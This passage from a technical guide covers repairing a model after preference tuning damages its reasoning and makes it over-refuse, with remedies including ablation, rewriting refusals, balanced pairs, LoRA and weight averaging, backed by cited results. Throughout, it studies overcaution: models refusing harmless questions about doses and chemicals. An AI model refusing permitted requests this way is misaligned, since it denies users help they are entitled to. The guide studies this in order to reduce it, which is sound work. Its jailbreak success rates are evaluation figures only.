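| Disappear | Recover | The safety pairs caused both losses | Repair the safety pairs |
| Disappear | Stay low | The safety pairs caused the refusals, but something else shortened the thinking | Retrain without the chat pairs |
| Remain | Recover | The safety pairs shortened the thinking, but the refusals have another source | Look for refusals among the chosen chat answers |
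| Remain | Stay low | Removing the safety pairs is not enough | Remove other slices, then look at training strength |

Thinking length and accuracy also might not recover together. If the thinking returns to its old length but mathematics accuracy stays low, early stopping was not the main problem, and the model may have lost some ability. If accuracy recovers while the thinking stays short, the shortening was probably harmless.

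The last row of the table does not rule out the safety pairs as a cause. The safety pairs and the chat pairs might each shorten the reasoning on their own, in which case removing only one slice would not fix the problem. Training on the safety pairs alone would test whether they are enough to cause it.

Removing 3,000 of the 12,000 pairs also cuts training by a quarter if the number of passes stays the same, which alone could reduce both losses. As a control, the team can remove 3,000 random chat pairs instead. If that helps just as much, the amount of training matters more than the safety pairs. Each version needs several random seeds, since results can differ as widely between seeds as Yuan's routing scores did.

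The checkpoint trained without safety pairs is for diagnosis, and the team should not expect to release it. It will probably lose the improvement on harmful prompts, but the team should measure this anyway. If it still refuses about 291 of the 300 harmful prompts, the safety pairs were doing harm with no visible benefit.

Training strength should be checked last because weaker training reduces almost any regression. A team that started by lowering the learning rate would probably see fewer refusals and better mathematics, but would learn nothing about whether the preference pairs were at fault. To test training strength, the team can vary the number of training steps, the learning rate and $\beta$, starting each run from the baseline because some damage can outlast a later cut in $\beta$. It should then compare runs that have reached the same benefit, such as the same refusal rate on harmful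 prompts. If the weaker run has a smaller regression at that point, the original training was too strong, but if the regression is just as large, the pairs need changing.

### An earlier checkpoint

Going back to an earlier checkpoint requires no further training, but it discards whatever the model learned afterwards, which is 3 points of win rate in the invented example. It also can't repair a loss already present in the first saved checkpoint, and different abilities may peak at different times, as routing and tool calls did in Yuan's model.

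Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared early stopping with other remedies on a three-billion-parameter model. As the model's reward rose during training, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its commonsense question answering improved and then declined. Early stopping reduced these declines but left the reward lower. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave a better trade-off.

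### Safety data in the model's own words

The thinking in safety data often comes from another model or a fixed template. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the mismatch between this text and the target model's own output causes much of the damage to reasoning. Before training, they asked the target model to restate each piece of thinking and each answer in its own words. They kept the original text if the result ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it.

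They trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on three safety datasets, with and without rewriting. DirectRefusal is the dataset of short, fixed thinking and refusals that did so much damage in *Safety Tax*. The reasoning column averages four benchmarks, and the safety column averages three sets of harmful prompts, including WildJailbreak.

| Training data | Reasoning | Safe answers | Safe answers on WildJailbreak |
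|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | 48.8% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the reasoning loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. In a check on a 32-billion-parameter model, DirectRefusal lowered the average reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0%, and the rewritten version raised it to 60.1%. Rewriting also weakened both models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. In the larger model, safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

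The results make a good case for trying this repair, but the explanation for them is less certain. Rewriting may also make a stock refusal longer and more varied, which could itself help. Xie and colleagues found that outputs on mathematics problems became less like the original model's as accuracy fell, which they link to stock safety phrases. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from refusals rather than failed reasoning. The evaluation also allowed only 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together. Before safety training, the reasoning model scored 28.7% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, possibly because the limit cut off its thinking.

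All of these runs used supervised training. In preference tuning, the team would rewrite the chosen answers, and Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect gives some reason to expect this to help, but none of these studies tested rewritten preference pairs. Generating the rewrites takes little work compared with writing new data by hand, though someone still has to check that the rewritten refusals decline the request.

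### Balancing the pairs

Using fewer safety examples may be an even simpler repair. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the average share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%. In a separate test, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as Xie and colleagues added more of the original data. A team with 3,000 safety pairs could well have more than it needs.

Training on fewer examples did not prevent over-refusal. Before this training, the model answered all of XSTest's harmless prompts. It answered 49.8% after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples and 51.8% after training on ten. With the full R1-ACT dataset, in which the reasoning first assesses whether a request is harmful, it answered 81.2%. With a ten-example subset containing only harmful requests, it answered 43.8%. The two R1-ACT versions differ in size as well as content, but the comparison suggests that the model needs training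 examples of requests it should answer.

To correct the refusals in the invented example, the team would add harmless questions about doses and chemicals, with a full answer chosen and a refusal rejected. The refusal-trigger experiments suggest making these questions by removing the harm from the team's own harmful prompts. To correct the shortened reasoning, the team would add problems where the chosen answer is long and correct and the rejected one is short and wrong. These problems should require long answers, or the model will learn to pad its answers to easy ones.

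Conflicts between the two kinds of data can remain. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use reinforcement learning on safety, reasoning and harmless prompts together and adjust the gradient when they conflict. If $g_s$ is the safety gradient and $g_r$ the reasoning gradient, the adjusted safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

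A safety step hurts reasoning only when the inner product is negative. In that case, the formula removes exactly the part of the step that works against reasoning. Otherwise, it changes nothing. The paper reports less over-refusal and no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps, and covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training mix, so it would not protect tool calls or Japanese if the mix contained neither.

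Balancing takes more work than rewriting because people have to write and check the new answers, and those who handle answers about medicine doses need the right expertise. The added pairs could also make the model answer some harmful requests that resemble the harmless ones.

### Keeping the chosen answers likely

If the chosen answers are good but have become less likely, the team can add a term that rewards their probability directly:

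$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term. In the invented question about whether 91 is prime, checkpoints A and B had the same DPO loss, although the probability of the chosen answer had risen to 60% in A and fallen to 15% in B. The negative log-probability $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is 0.51 for A and 1.90 for B, so the new loss is lower for A.

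When Pan and colleagues trained on pairs with short chosen answers, accuracy was higher with such a term than without it, and FlipGuard's similar term protected mathematics performance. Yuan's runs also included one but still lost 30 points on routing. The term keeps the answers in the pairs likely but does not directly protect tasks that the pairs leave out. It can also make matters worse, because with the invented safety pairs it would train the model harder on the refusals that may be causing the problem.

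*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence by comparing six training methods on the same data. Two of them are DPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), and ORPO adds an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answers to a preference term. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, then tried five kinds of jailbreak. Averaged over all amounts of training, the attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time with DPO and 6.8% with ORPO. On the other three datasets, the two methods differed by less than a percentage point.

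ORPO's advantage also came with lower capability. After 800,000 tokens of training, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of GSM8K problems, with an attack success rate of 8.7%. Inoculation prompting, which asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model connects that behaviour with being asked, solved 73.5%, with an attack success rate of 9.3%. A third method penalises drift from the original model. The paper credits it with limiting vulnerability, but its average attack success rate on GSM8K was 11.5%, the highest of the six. It may do better with long training, which the average would hide. The paper's formula for DPO leaves out the reference model, so the comparison may not carry over exactly to the usual method. I would not choose a loss on this evidence alone.

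### Training fewer weights

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the change. With $r = 1$, a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix needs 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. This reduces the resources needed for training and restricts the directions in which the model can change.

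Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, compared full training with low-rank adapters, using DirectRefusal on three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Full training changed most layers of the largest model in many directions (an effective rank of about 40 to 100). Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full training did on 310 harmful requests, and kept scores in mathematics, science and coding close to the original ones, with slight drops, for example in the 14-billion-parameter model's coding. Adapting only 16 of that model's 48 layers worked nearly as well if they were the middle ones.

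The proposed explanation is that refusing takes a simple change to the weights, while reasoning depends on many directions and can withstand changes to a few of them. In a simplified linear model, the damage grows with the adapter's unneeded rank and shrinks as the original ability becomes more complex, so simple abilities should be more at risk. This prediction held in a 1.5-billion-parameter instruction model, where adapters gave no good balance between safety and usefulness. The same explanation might account for why Yuan's model got so much worse at routing, a task with only five labels, when training changed 0.034% of its parameters.

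The title overstates the result, because the evaluation covered safety and reasoning but not over-refusal, and the training used supervised refusals. In the invented example, a restricted update could preserve the model's mathematical ability and still leave it refusing questions about doses.

### Averaging with the baseline

Averaging needs no further training. The team mixes the two sets of weights,

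$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}},$$

and tests several values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, used it specifically to reduce negative flips. When they updated small text classifiers with new training data, averaging the old and new weights cut the flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the new model's accuracy. They repeated this with ten seeds on three datasets, but a classifier that chooses one label is a long way from a chat model.

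Lin and colleagues found that averaging beat nearly all the other remedies they tried, including adapters, penalties on weight changes and early stopping. Replaying pretraining data did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed data as tuning data. They also tested averaging with a different mixing weight for each of three parts of the network. In Zephyr-7B-β, a model tuned with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32% and reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are small and reported without error bars, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not eliminate the alignment tax.

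The paper recommends $\alpha = 0.2$, which by its formula keeps only a fifth of the change from tuning. That seems surprisingly little for a model that loses none of its alignment, so the experiments may have put $\alpha$ on the old model instead, as Schumann and colleagues do. A team should test a range of values instead of copying one.

Averaging can also restore calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed the weights of pretrained models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, giving the pretrained weights a 10% share cut the calibration error on a set of reasoning tasks from 0.198 to 0.074, while accuracy went from 50.7% to 51.0%. For two larger Gemma models, the best mixture was over 4 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the tuned version. Part of that gain recovered accuracy lost in tuning, since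 the pretrained Gemma models had scored 1.6 and 2.6 points higher than the tuned ones.

Hugging Face used the same idea to repair SmolLM3. It averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints, then mixed the result with an earlier checkpoint that was good at long inputs, weighting the average at 0.9 and the earlier checkpoint at 0.1. This recovered the base model's RULER score at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. In the invented example, the team could mix the late checkpoint with the baseline and test whether the mixture keeps the higher win rate while losing less elsewhere.

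Mixing in older weights can bring back older faults. Hu and colleagues found more toxic text as the pretrained model's share of the mixture increased, and they warn that any merged model needs full safety testing. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that merging can make generated text break down even when overall performance appears to improve, based on sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A tester who checks only benchmark averages might release such a model.

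### Testing the repaired checkpoint

A repaired checkpoint is a new model, so the team needs to rerun the whole suite. Rewritten refusals restored reasoning but weakened resistance to jailbreaks, and someone who reran only the mathematics items would have missed the weakened resistance. The team should still compare results with the original baseline, because a category can improve greatly over the rejected checkpoint and remain well below what users have now.

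Repeated repair makes the development suite a less reliable test, because the team uses it both to choose checkpoints and to write training pairs that address its failures. A pair someone writes after reading a failed dose question will probably resemble that question more than it resembles what users will ask next month. Scores on the suite can then recover fully even if the model has learned little beyond how to answer the suite's questions.

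The held-out suite also becomes less reliable if the team keeps using it. Its maintainer can slow this by reporting only a verdict for each category and keeping the failed items private. The verdicts will still influence the next repair, so the team should record how many repairs it has tried and use new held-out items for each final decision.

Newly written items also show whether a repair works on questions other than the old ones. In the invented example, the team could write new harmless questions about doses and chemicals and test the baseline, the rejected checkpoint and the repaired checkpoint on them. If the repaired checkpoint answers the old questions but refuses many of the new ones, its refusals are still too broad.
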